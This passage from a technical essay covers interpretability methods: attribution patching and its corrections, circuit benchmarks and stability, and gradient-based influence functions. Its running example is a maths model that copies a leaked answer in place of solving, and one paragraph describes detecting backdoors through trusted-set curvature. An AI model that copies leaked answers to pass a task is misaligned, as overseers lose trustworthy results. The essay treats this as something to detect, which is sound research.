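Zhang and Wang add the missing curvature to the estimate. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's activation. Taylor's theorem splits the error of attribution patching into two parts:

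exact effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6 in size, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and L is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian varies along the patch. Doubling the change multiplies the quadratic term by 4 and this bound by 8, so the quadratic term makes up most of the error when the change is small.

The correction doesn't require the full Hessian, only its product with δ:

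1. Compute the gradient of the score, and keep a record of the calculation so that it can be differentiated again.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate this number with respect to the activation. The result is Hδ.
4. Multiply by δ, halve the result and add it to the original estimate.

For the score a² and a patch that changes a from 1 to 2, the gradient is 2, the Hessian is 2 and δ is 1. The corrected estimate is 2 + ½ × 2 = 3, which is exact because this score has no terms above second order.

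The same quantities give a reliability score:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimated effect|

Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. The score is ½ in the example, where the estimate of 2 is off by half its size. When the score is near 1, curvature can make the true effect about twice the estimate or close to zero.

For larger changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K equal steps, compute a new gradient and curvature at the start of each step, and add up the results. Each step's remainder shrinks with the cube of the step size, and there are K steps, so the bound on the total remainder falls as 1/K².

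They tested the method on models with 124 million to 9 billion weights. One task used name prompts, and the others asked for facts or for a year later than a given one. Their main measure takes the five components with the largest exact effects and expresses the average error of their estimates as a percentage of the range of exact effects. These are some of the results for attention heads:

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps |
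|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |

On the name prompts, five steps removed 82 per cent of the error in Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, because the changes in activation were too large for a quadratic approximation. For example, let the score be a² − a³/3 and let the patch move a from 0 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 9 = 0. The slope at 0 is also 0, so attribution patching correctly estimates no effect. The quadratic correction adds 9, because it leaves out the cubic term that would cancel it. With K steps the error is 9/K², or 0.36 for five steps.

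The results on factual prompts are harder to explain. In Gemma-2-2B, ten-point integrated gradients on single heads left an error of 40.57 per cent, almost the same as the five-step correction. Integrated gradients should converge on the exact effect as points are added, so either the score changes very abruptly along these paths, or much of the measured error comes from something other than the curvature that both methods address.

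How much correction helps also depends on the component. It reduced the typical error by 56 to 67 per cent for neurons measured before their activation function, but by only 2 to 7 per cent for neurons measured after it. Uncorrected estimates for the second group had errors of only about 4 to 6 per cent, because the patch does not have to pass through that function. For learned features at two layers of GPT-2 Small, uncorrected estimates already correlated with the exact effects at above 0.999.

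Correction can still change which components a researcher finds. One head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small, which detects repeated names, has the seventh-largest effect on the name prompts, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. A single correction step moved it up to 12th, and its reliability score of 1.32 marked the original estimate as doubtful. The correction hardly changed the overall ranking of the model's 144 heads. Testing the top 30 heads exactly would also have found this one, using 30 forward passes.

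### Effects that appear only together

Exact tests of one component at a time can miss components that have a backup, and a backup can exist even within a single attention head. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens that carry the values 1, 1 and 0. Removing the attention score of either of the first two tokens moves its weight to the other, which carries the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only if both scores are removed. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. They found it in every input they examined, an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset.

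The gradient vanishes in the same situation. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on token j, and let gⱼ be the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The gradient for the attention score of token j is then

sⱼ × (sum over the other tokens k of sₖ × (gⱼ − gₖ))

If all the heavily attended tokens carry the same information, their g values are equal and the differences are zero. Raising one token's attention score then takes weight from other tokens that carry the same information.

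Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, changes the backward pass in three ways. First, it recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly, so tokens with different information enter the sum and the gradient no longer vanishes. Second, it holds the normalisation scale constant, because rescaling would amplify the remaining components when one is removed. Third, it halves the gradient where two signals multiply each other. If a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product at x = 3 is 12 × 15 = 180. The gradient is 120, so attribution patching predicts that setting x to 0 will lower the product by 360, twice the true amount. Halving the gradient corrects the prediction to 180.

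GIM still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores circuits by how much of the model's performance they recover, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain attribution patching of connections. On multiple-choice questions with a small Qwen model, GIM scored 2.47 and exact patching of each connection scored 0.85. Because GIM is an approximation, it could only beat the exact test by measuring something different. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the signs of the estimates when choosing connections, GIM and EAP-IG scored about the same.

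Zhang and Wang measured GIM against the exact effects of single heads, and it did worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. On Llama's name prompts, its error was 30.56 per cent, compared with 19.78 per cent without any correction. This follows from GIM's design. In the example with three tokens, the exact effect of each attention score on its own is zero, so any credit that GIM gives the scores counts as an error. Halving can also be wrong for a single component. If a component feeds only the query, removing its contribution lowers the product by 180. The ordinary gradient predicts this correctly, but GIM predicts 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 is too coarse in such cases.

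The choice of error measure also matters. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M that was not limited to the top five heads, Zhang and Wang found that GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent, AtP\* to 2.9 per cent, and the one-step curvature correction to 1.0 per cent.

Predicting what will happen when one head is disabled requires the isolated effect, while finding everything that takes part in a mechanism with backups requires something closer to the joint effect. But GIM assumes that all the interacting attention scores always change together, and Edin and colleagues call this a naive assumption that may fail for some inputs and models.

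### Is the correction cheaper than the test?

Attribution patching uses one backward pass for all components, but correcting each component separately for curvature takes more compute. Correcting component i requires multiplying the Hessian by a change in that component alone, so each component needs its own product. Zhang and Wang count one forward and two backward passes per product. Even without weight gradients, one product takes about three times the compute of an exact patch, and five steps take about fifteen times. Components can share the first gradient calculation, but differentiating it again still means going back through both the forward and the backward pass for each component. Correcting a component therefore takes more compute than patching it exactly, and it leaves an error that exact patching doesn't.

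Timings support this count. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed the methods on the feed-forward neurons of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 in each layer. Correcting 256 neurons took 18.7 seconds per layer, or about 0.07 seconds per neuron. Patching all 14,336 exactly took 53 to 125 seconds depending on the task, or 0.004 to 0.009 seconds per neuron. The five-step correction of 256 neurons took 169 seconds, longer than patching the whole layer exactly. Part of the gap comes from the implementation, since exact patches are easy to run in batches. On another model, where exact patches ran 16 at a time and Hessian products ran one at a time, one product took about as long as 15 patches. Two of the three researchers had developed the curvature correction, so they had no obvious reason to make it look slow.

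Multiplying the Hessian by all the components' changes at once corrects every estimate with a single product. Zhang and Wang describe this when they explain how their method scales, and on Pythia-410M they report 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. But each component's result then includes its interactions with all the others. For the score xy, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, the joint product adds ½ to each estimate, while the isolated effects are 0. Integrated gradients on a joint path also give ½ for each input. The theory's accuracy results for isolated effects therefore don't apply to the faster joint product.

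The same problem affects Zhang and Wang's proposal to correct only doubtful estimates. They suggest screening all components with attribution patching, then correcting only those with a reliability score above a threshold. On GPT-2's name prompts, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97 per cent of the improvement for 28 per cent of the compute. However, the reliability score contains the term ½ δᵀHδ, which is the correction itself, so anyone who has computed the score for every component can correct every estimate with one addition. The proposal saves compute only if the score can be obtained with less computation, or if the flagged components get a multi-step correction. Even then, patching the flagged components exactly would take less compute.

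The saving also depends on the threshold. At 0.3, the procedure flagged 7 to 19 per cent of components in three models and reduced the median error by 10 to 30 per cent. Correcting every head in the same models reduced it by 72 to 90 per cent. On Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the components it flagged had estimates that far off. The theory behind the score helps explain when attribution patching fails, but using the score as a routine warning takes more compute than the test it would help to avoid.

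### Learning from a few exact tests

Zhang, Zheng and Wang's method, Guided-AP, uses its extra compute for exact tests. Each test replaces one estimate with the true effect and shows how far off that estimate was. If other estimates have similar errors, the same measurement can improve them too.

For a single prompt, the method allows 256 exact tests per layer. It runs attribution patching, sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates and tests 64 of them, spread evenly from the smallest estimate to the largest. It then takes the median error of these 64 and adds it to the estimate for every neuron it does not test. It uses the remaining 192 tests on the neurons with the largest estimates.

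On Gemma-2-9B, Zhang, Zheng and Wang compared Guided-AP with using the same running time to test more of the top-ranked neurons. Guided-AP's average error was 17 per cent lower on name prompts, 20 per cent lower on subject–verb agreement and 26 per cent lower on factual prompts. The sample used to find the median error has to be representative. When they took the median from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates instead, the shift made the remaining estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

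These percentages overstate the practical gain. In a comparison on 30 of the name prompts, the total error of plain attribution patching was only 1.47 per cent of the total effect. Testing more neurons reduced it to 1.29 per cent, and Guided-AP reduced it to 0.95 per cent. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP is therefore more useful for getting accurate values for thousands of neurons than for finding the few that matter most.

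How much time Guided-AP saves depends on the accuracy required. To bring the error below 1 per cent on name prompts, simple testing needed 2,416 tests and 16.4 seconds per layer, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, simple testing needed only 32 tests and 0.4 seconds, so it was faster than Guided-AP. On factual prompts, Guided-AP's error stayed at 1.20 per cent, above the target.

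In this comparison, the curvature correction did worse than simply testing more neurons. On name prompts, correcting 256 neurons took 18.7 seconds and left an error of 1.32 per cent, while testing more neurons took 2.6 seconds and left an error of 1.29 per cent. Any proposed correction should be compared with testing more neurons, because beating uncorrected attribution patching does not show that the extra compute was worthwhile.

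Guided-AP can also use exact measurements from earlier prompts to correct its estimates on new ones. For two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion weights, Zhang, Zheng and Wang made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts. They calculated the average error for each measured head and added it to that head's average estimate over 100 new prompts. On factual prompts, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75 per cent in one model and 79 per cent in the other, with no exact measurements on the new prompts. Only 13 to 18 per cent of the heads had been measured, which suggests a small group of heads caused most of the error.

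On name prompts, however, the same procedure raised one model's error by 52 per cent and made no clear difference to the other's. A likely cause is that the procedure measures heads mainly on prompts where their estimates are large, and their errors on those prompts may not be typical. It had no established benefit on subject–verb agreement either. Where the correction did help, the compute used to set it up would be recovered only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an investigation of a few dozen suspicious responses, it makes more sense to rank the components with attribution patching, apply the query and key fix, and use the remaining compute for exact tests.

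The table lists how many passes each method needs for one pair of prompts. L is the number of layers, n the number of points on a path, and k or K the number of steps.

| Method | Passes needed | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 1 forward per component, plus 2 | None: it measures isolated effects exactly |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | None: this is the estimate to be repaired |
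| AtP\*, query and key fix | Less than 2 further forward | Saturated attention |
| AtP\*, GradDrop | L further backward, or about half with reuse | Direct and indirect effects that cancel |
| Integrated gradients, one component at a time | n forward and n backward per component | Slopes that change along the patch |
| Integrated gradients, all components together | About n forward and n backward in total | Changing slopes, but for a joint change |
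| EAP-GP | k steps in sequence, with 2 gradients each | Flat stretches on a straight path |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | Misleading slopes in activation functions and normalisation |
| GIM | 2 forward, 1 backward | Self-repair and double counting, for a joint change |
| Curvature correction, one step | 1 forward and 2 backward per component | The quadratic part of the error |
| Curvature correction, K steps | K forward and 2K backward per component | The quadratic part and much of the remainder |
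| Guided-AP, single prompt | Attribution patching, plus 256 exact tests per layer | Errors that many components share |
| Guided-AP, many prompts | 1,600 exact tests once, then attribution patching only | Errors that recur from prompt to prompt |

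## Do the components found this way make up the mechanism?

The highest-scoring components may not make up the mechanism, even if every score is exact. Each score measures the effect of changing one component while the rest of the model stays as it was, but a circuit is a claim about what many components do together.

### Two heads that back each other up

Suppose two attention heads in the maths model, A and B, can each carry the leaked answer, and the model copies it if at least one does. Corrupting either head alone in a run with the leak has no effect, so a circuit built from the top-ranked components leaves out both. If the scores come instead from restoring heads in a run without the leak, both rank at the top. Either way, only a test of both heads together shows that they are alternatives.

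Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 on name prompts. Removing any one of three particular connections left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. The three connections form a single path, so removing one already breaks it. A simple backup therefore doesn't explain why removing a second one lowered accuracy so much.

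Scoring components one at a time misses interactions between them. When two components are patched together, the effect is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction. Zhang and Wang write the leading term of this interaction as δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, where δᵢ and δⱼ are the changes patching makes to the two components' activations and Hᵢⱼ holds the second derivatives of the score with respect to both components. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 such pairs, too many to measure routinely.

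### Faithful, complete and minimal

To build a circuit from scores, researchers usually keep the highest-scoring connections and switch off the rest, often by giving them their values from the corrupted prompt. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that a less strict method, which keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

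Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, measure a circuit's faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that would be right for the corrupted prompt, and m(nothing) is the value of m with every connection switched off. If m is 3 for the full model and 2.4 for the circuit, and m(nothing) is −3, then faithfulness is 5.4 / 6 = 0.9.

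A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. Chen and colleagues test this by running the model without the circuit, which should reduce its accuracy to chance if the circuit is complete. A circuit is minimal if removing any part makes it less faithful.

In the example with two heads, A alone is faithful and minimal, but it is incomplete because the model still copies without it. A and B together are complete but not minimal, because either can be removed without stopping the copying. No choice of heads passes all three tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term overdetermination for cases where several mechanisms are each sufficient, and recommends more targeted interventions to resolve them. Disabling A in the full model doesn't stop the copying, so A alone is not the mechanism, even though it is a faithful circuit.

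A search that removes one part at a time can also miss a minimal circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with three units whose combined output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, for x between 0 and 1. The first two units cancel, so the third alone produces the correct output, x. But removing only the first or only the third gives 0, and removing only the second gives 2x. Each removal makes the output wrong, so the search keeps all three units.

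### What the benchmark found

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares circuits on four tasks: name prompts, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions. It uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, Gemma 2 with 2 billion, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a specially trained model whose circuit is known.

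Each method produces circuits of several sizes, starting at 0.1 per cent of the connections, and the benchmark plots their faithfulness against size. CPR is the area under this curve, and is higher for methods that find components that help with the task. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so it also gets worse when a circuit outperforms the model, which can happen if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size, its CPR is 1.5 and its CMD is 0.5. Circuits that matched the model's behaviour exactly would score 1 and 0. CMD is more relevant to finding a hidden mechanism, because the aim is to explain what the model does, including its mistakes. Both measures favour small circuits, but neither involves running the model without the circuit, so a backup elsewhere in the model can go unnoticed.

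The table compares four methods: attribution patching of connections; EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several points; exact patching of each connection; and a learned mask, which an optimiser trains to switch off as many connections as possible while preserving the model's output. The first three results columns give CMD, for which lower is better. The last gives the AUROC for the known circuit, which is the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it.

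| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

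Exact patching was best for GPT-2 but much worse than the gradient methods elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that the effects of individual connections may not predict the effect of removing many at once. But the learned mask, which considers many connections together, wasn't the best method either.

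EAP-IG between inputs had the best average on both measures. On the larger models, exact patching took too long and the learned mask needed too much memory. Averaging gradients didn't always help on these models. On the harder science questions with Llama, plain attribution patching had a CMD of 0.18, compared with 0.22 and 0.37 for the two versions of EAP-IG.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries from three teams. One team averaged the scores of three gradient methods and a learned mask. On GPT-2's name prompts this gave a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG between inputs and 2.30 for exact patching. Another team recalculated the scores on resampled prompts and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. Combined with a better procedure for selecting connections, this did about as well as the best earlier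 methods on most tasks. But on Llama's multiple-choice questions its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for attribution patching.

### Other prompts and other tasks

A circuit can score well on the benchmark without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, name prompts, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. They scored every component on each of 1,000 prompts per task, and defined the task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10 per cent for at least half of the prompts.

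They did this with EAP-IG and with RelP, which replaces gradients with propagation coefficients, and at two levels of detail, first with attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, then with single neurons. Consistency is the share of each prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they disabled the task's own circuit, then each of the other tasks' circuits, and compared the drops in accuracy.

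| Circuits made of | Method | Median consistency | Extra drop from disabling the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Disabling one task's circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks damaged other tasks almost as much as its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were feed-forward blocks. The other three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task. Such components may be necessary for addition only because every task depends on them. Components that belonged to one task's circuit and not another's were also rarely specific to that task. Addition was an exception, as disabling its exclusive components removed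 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

Disabling a neuron circuit harmed its own task much more than other tasks, which fits Han and colleagues' finding that disabling selected neurons mainly affected tasks in the same domain. But few neurons recurred across prompts, and on name prompts, disabling the recurring neurons didn't lower accuracy. Learned features in Gemma 2 behaved much like neurons. These results suggest that in the maths model, a circuit of heads and blocks might explain copying across many problems, but disabling it could also damage honest solving. A circuit of neurons might be more selective but miss many instances of copying.

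The choice of method affected which components were found even more than the task did. Overlap between circuits was measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The main results also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. They did not test larger models or tasks that require generating text over several steps.

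### How much do circuits vary?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, looked for the source of this variation. When they computed effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, the effect of a typical connection still varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So some of the variation comes from the model using a connection differently on different prompts, and the approximation adds more.

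Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawing prompts at random and allowing repeats. The resulting circuits had an average pairwise overlap of 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated prompts and 0.799 for paraphrases. Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones, possibly because resampling with repeats leaves out over a third of the original prompts each time. The figures are also not fully comparable, because they did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks.

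The circuit found also depended on the settings. For a small Llama model on a task where the answer is a later year, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10, with an overlap of 0.086. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model on similar shares of prompts, 19 and 20 per cent. On name prompts, the circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so differences between them are weak evidence about the model's mechanism.

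Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. The average EAP-IG circuit in their study does not meet that standard.

### When should a circuit stay the same?

Stability may also be evidence of what the model has learned. Sun argues that a model which has learned a general procedure should use the same circuit wherever that procedure applies. To test this, Sun kept a score for every connection instead of selecting a subset, and compared how the connections ranked in different versions of a task.

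On addition problems with numbers of one to eight digits, the rankings in Gemma 2 fell into about five families. The rankings for problems with the longer number first were in different families from those for problems with the longer number second, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Swapping the numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 per cent. The model seems to have learned partly separate procedures for the two orders.

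A stable circuit is a good sign only when the correct procedure also stays the same. In logical expressions containing only "not", brackets never change the answer, but the ranking of connections in phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, changed when brackets were present, and its performance fell by 40 per cent. When "and" was added, brackets could change the answer, so a different ranking was to be expected, and accuracy fell less. These correlations come from a few models and don't show that a change of circuit caused the errors.

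### Several valid circuits, or an unreliable method?

Makou and colleagues argue that different circuits can be equally good descriptions of the same computation. They had five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion weights) copy a sequence of tokens, and varied only how common the tokens were. ACDC, the search by exact patching, produced 75 circuits, which differed with token frequency. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The computation also still worked when they swapped internal activations between rare and common tokens.

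These tests might have missed a real difference, so Makou and colleagues also trained small models to use two different rules, depending on a cue. They confirmed by direct intervention that the rules relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference. This control makes the negative result more convincing, although the tests could still miss very small differences or ones at particular token positions.

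*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) challenges this interpretation. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make when looking for GPT-2 Small's circuit for name prompts, and 7,561 combinations of those choices produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. Interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts, but these agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

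But a third of these circuits had just ten connections, and average accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on circuit size. Circuits with near-chance accuracy will naturally differ. Some of the choices also changed the corrupted prompts, which partly define the task, as Mueller and colleagues point out. The experiment is good evidence that reasonable settings can lead to conflicting accounts, but weaker evidence against there being several faithful circuits.

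Chen and colleagues searched for alternative circuits by penalising overlap with one they had already found. For name prompts, they obtained two circuits that each had more than 1,100 connections and 100 per cent accuracy but shared only 96 connections. Removing either circuit reduced the model's accuracy to about 46 per cent. Removing the first leaves all but 96 of the second's connections in place, so the model should stay accurate if the second is an independent route. Either some of those 96 are essential, or the connections that remain in the model interfere with the answer. In line with the first explanation, the 11 connections common to 20 such circuits achieved over 90 per cent accuracy on their own. However, when Chen and colleagues treated two sentence patterns as separate tasks, they found circuits that avoided the three most important connections.

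More data can help separate the two explanations. Circuits that differ only because of estimation error should converge as the number of prompts grows, whereas real alternatives would remain even with unlimited data. Each circuit should also work on the prompts used to find the others, and reproduce the model's answer on each prompt, including its mistakes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds a comparison with a network whose weights are random. If the same method finds an equally convincing circuit in the random network, the original circuit is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

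Showing that two circuits are independent routes requires disabling each separately, and then both together, in the full model. In the example with heads A and B, the maths model would keep copying with either head disabled and stop only with both disabled.

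## How do parameter gradients show that two inputs rely on the same mechanism?

A circuit describes how a model handles one kind of prompt. Parameter gradients let us compare two inputs without listing any components. A small change to the weights should affect both answers alike if the model uses the same weights in the same way for both, whereas a change that alters one answer should leave the other unchanged if the mechanisms are separate. With the maths model, one could start from a response known to have copied the leaked answer and check whether the same weight changes affect a new response.

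### Nudging the weights

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, turned this idea into a measure. Let g(x) be the gradient of the model's output on input x, with one entry per weight. The smallest weight change that raises this output by ε is ε g(x) / ‖g(x)‖². To first order, the same change alters the output on another input x′ by

ε × g(x) · g(x′) / ‖g(x)‖²

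The numerator is the gradient dot product. Most later work uses the gradient of the loss on each example instead. A positive product then means a small step that lowers one loss also lowers the other, and a zero product means the step leaves the other loss unchanged.

The dot product reflects more than a resemblance between activations. For one layer and one token, let a be the activation vector that enters the layer and s the gradient that comes back to it. The dot product of two parameter gradients is then

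(a · a′) × (s · s′)

Two inputs' gradients at a layer have a large similarity only if the layer received similar activations for both inputs and its output affected the result in a similar way. Comparing activations tests only the first condition. Charpiat and colleagues proved that in a network that uses each weight only once, two inputs with equal gradients also have equal activations wherever an activation affects the output. Transformers apply the same weights at every token, so equal gradients guarantee only that certain sums over tokens are equal.

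Loss gradients also shrink as the model assigns more probability to the target token. The gradient at that token's logit is p − 1, where p is the token's probability, so it is fifty times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients removes this effect and gives the cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives the loss version from the effect of a training step. A step of size η on example z changes the weights by −η g(z), which lowers the loss on another example z′ by about η g(z) · g(z′). The paper's method, TracIn, adds up these products over copies of the model saved during training. In a small digit classifier, the first-order estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss after single steps. The product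 also applies to an example that was never in the training data, because it estimates what a step on that example would do.

### The influence function

The dot product treats every weight change as equally easy, but in a trained model some changes would damage performance on many other examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took this into account with a formula from statistics. It estimates how the loss on a query q would change if training gave slightly more weight to an example z and then settled at a new minimum:

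1. At the trained weights, the average training loss is at a minimum, so its gradient is zero.
2. Add ε times the loss on z. At the new minimum, the gradient of the combined loss must also be zero. If Δ is the change in the weights and H is the Hessian of the average training loss with respect to the weights, then to first order HΔ + ε g(z) = 0.
3. Solving for the change gives Δ = −ε H⁻¹ g(z).
4. The loss on q then changes by g(q) · Δ = −ε g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

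Leaving out −ε gives the score:

influence = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

With this sign convention, a positive score means giving z more weight would lower the loss on q. The score stays the same when q and z are swapped, so it suits comparing two inputs.

The Hessian H measures how sharply the training loss curves as the weights move in each direction. The weights can move a long way in directions of low curvature but only a little in directions of high curvature, where even a small move would raise the loss on other training examples. Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ divides its component in each direction by the curvature there. Koh and Liang describe this as accounting for the "resistance" of the other training points.

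For example, suppose a model has two weights and its average training loss near the minimum is 5w₁² + ½w₂². The curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The query's gradient is (2, 1).

| Example | Gradient | Dot product with the query | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 8 | 8 / 10 = 0.8 |
| B | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 / 1 = 3 |

The dot product ranks A first, and the influence function ranks B first. A single training step of size 0.1 on A moves w₁ by −0.4 and lowers the query's loss by 0.8, but also raises the average training loss by 0.8. If A instead gets an extra weight of 0.1 throughout training, w₁ settles at −0.04, and the query's loss falls by 0.08. The same extra weight on B moves w₂ to −0.3 and lowers the query's loss by 0.3.

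In the maths model, the first weight might help to write numbers, which every answer requires, and the second might help to copy a leaked ID. The dot product would then match a copied response with any other maths response, while the influence function would match it with another copied one. This works only if the curvature is computed on problems without a leak, because the copying weight could also have high curvature on the leaky training data.

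In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compute the curvature on a trusted set of examples, on which the model uses its normal mechanisms. They argue that a backdoor must lie mostly in directions where this curvature is low, because otherwise it would disturb the model's ordinary behaviour. The argument is less convincing for a shortcut that reuses parts of the normal mechanisms.

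Koh and Liang show that the correction matters in a simple classifier they trained to tell images of the digit 1 from images of the digit 7. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images have a non-negative dot product. When they included it, they found that many of the training 7s were harmful.

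Influence can also be nonzero for two inputs that use different weights. Suppose a model has two weights, its Hessian has 2 in each diagonal entry and 1 in each off-diagonal entry, and the two inputs' gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot product of the gradients is zero, but the influence is −1/3. Counting the first example more heavily in training lowers the first weight, and the second weight rises to compensate, which increases the loss on the second example. A nonzero influence is therefore evidence that the two inputs depend on related weights, but it doesn't prove that they share a mechanism.

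### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that the change is small. Neural networks rarely meet the first two conditions. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss has many directions with zero or negative curvature. Applying the inverse Hessian divides the part of the gradient in each direction by the curvature there, so the inverse doesn't exist if any curvature is zero, and a curvature of 0.001 multiplies that part of the gradient by a thousand.

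The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H with H + λI. The choice of λ can change the ranking. In the example with two weights, B ranks first while λ is below 4.4, and A ranks first above that. When λ is very large, the curvature hardly matters, and the ranking is the same as with the plain dot product.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why influence scores often fail to predict the result of retraining a network without an example. Most of the mismatch came from three sources:

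- Retraining starts from random weights, while the formula starts from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the weights close to their current values.
- Retraining may continue past the point where the original training stopped, which changes the model for reasons unrelated to the example.

Errors from the first-order approximation and from solving the equations inexactly were at least ten times smaller in most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead estimate fairly accurately what would happen if one removed an example's effect from the current model while keeping the model's weights and other predictions close to what they are.

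This is a drawback for predicting what a retrained model would do. It matters less for comparing mechanisms, because the comparison is about the existing model, and a model retrained from scratch might learn a different mechanism.

### Approximating the curvature

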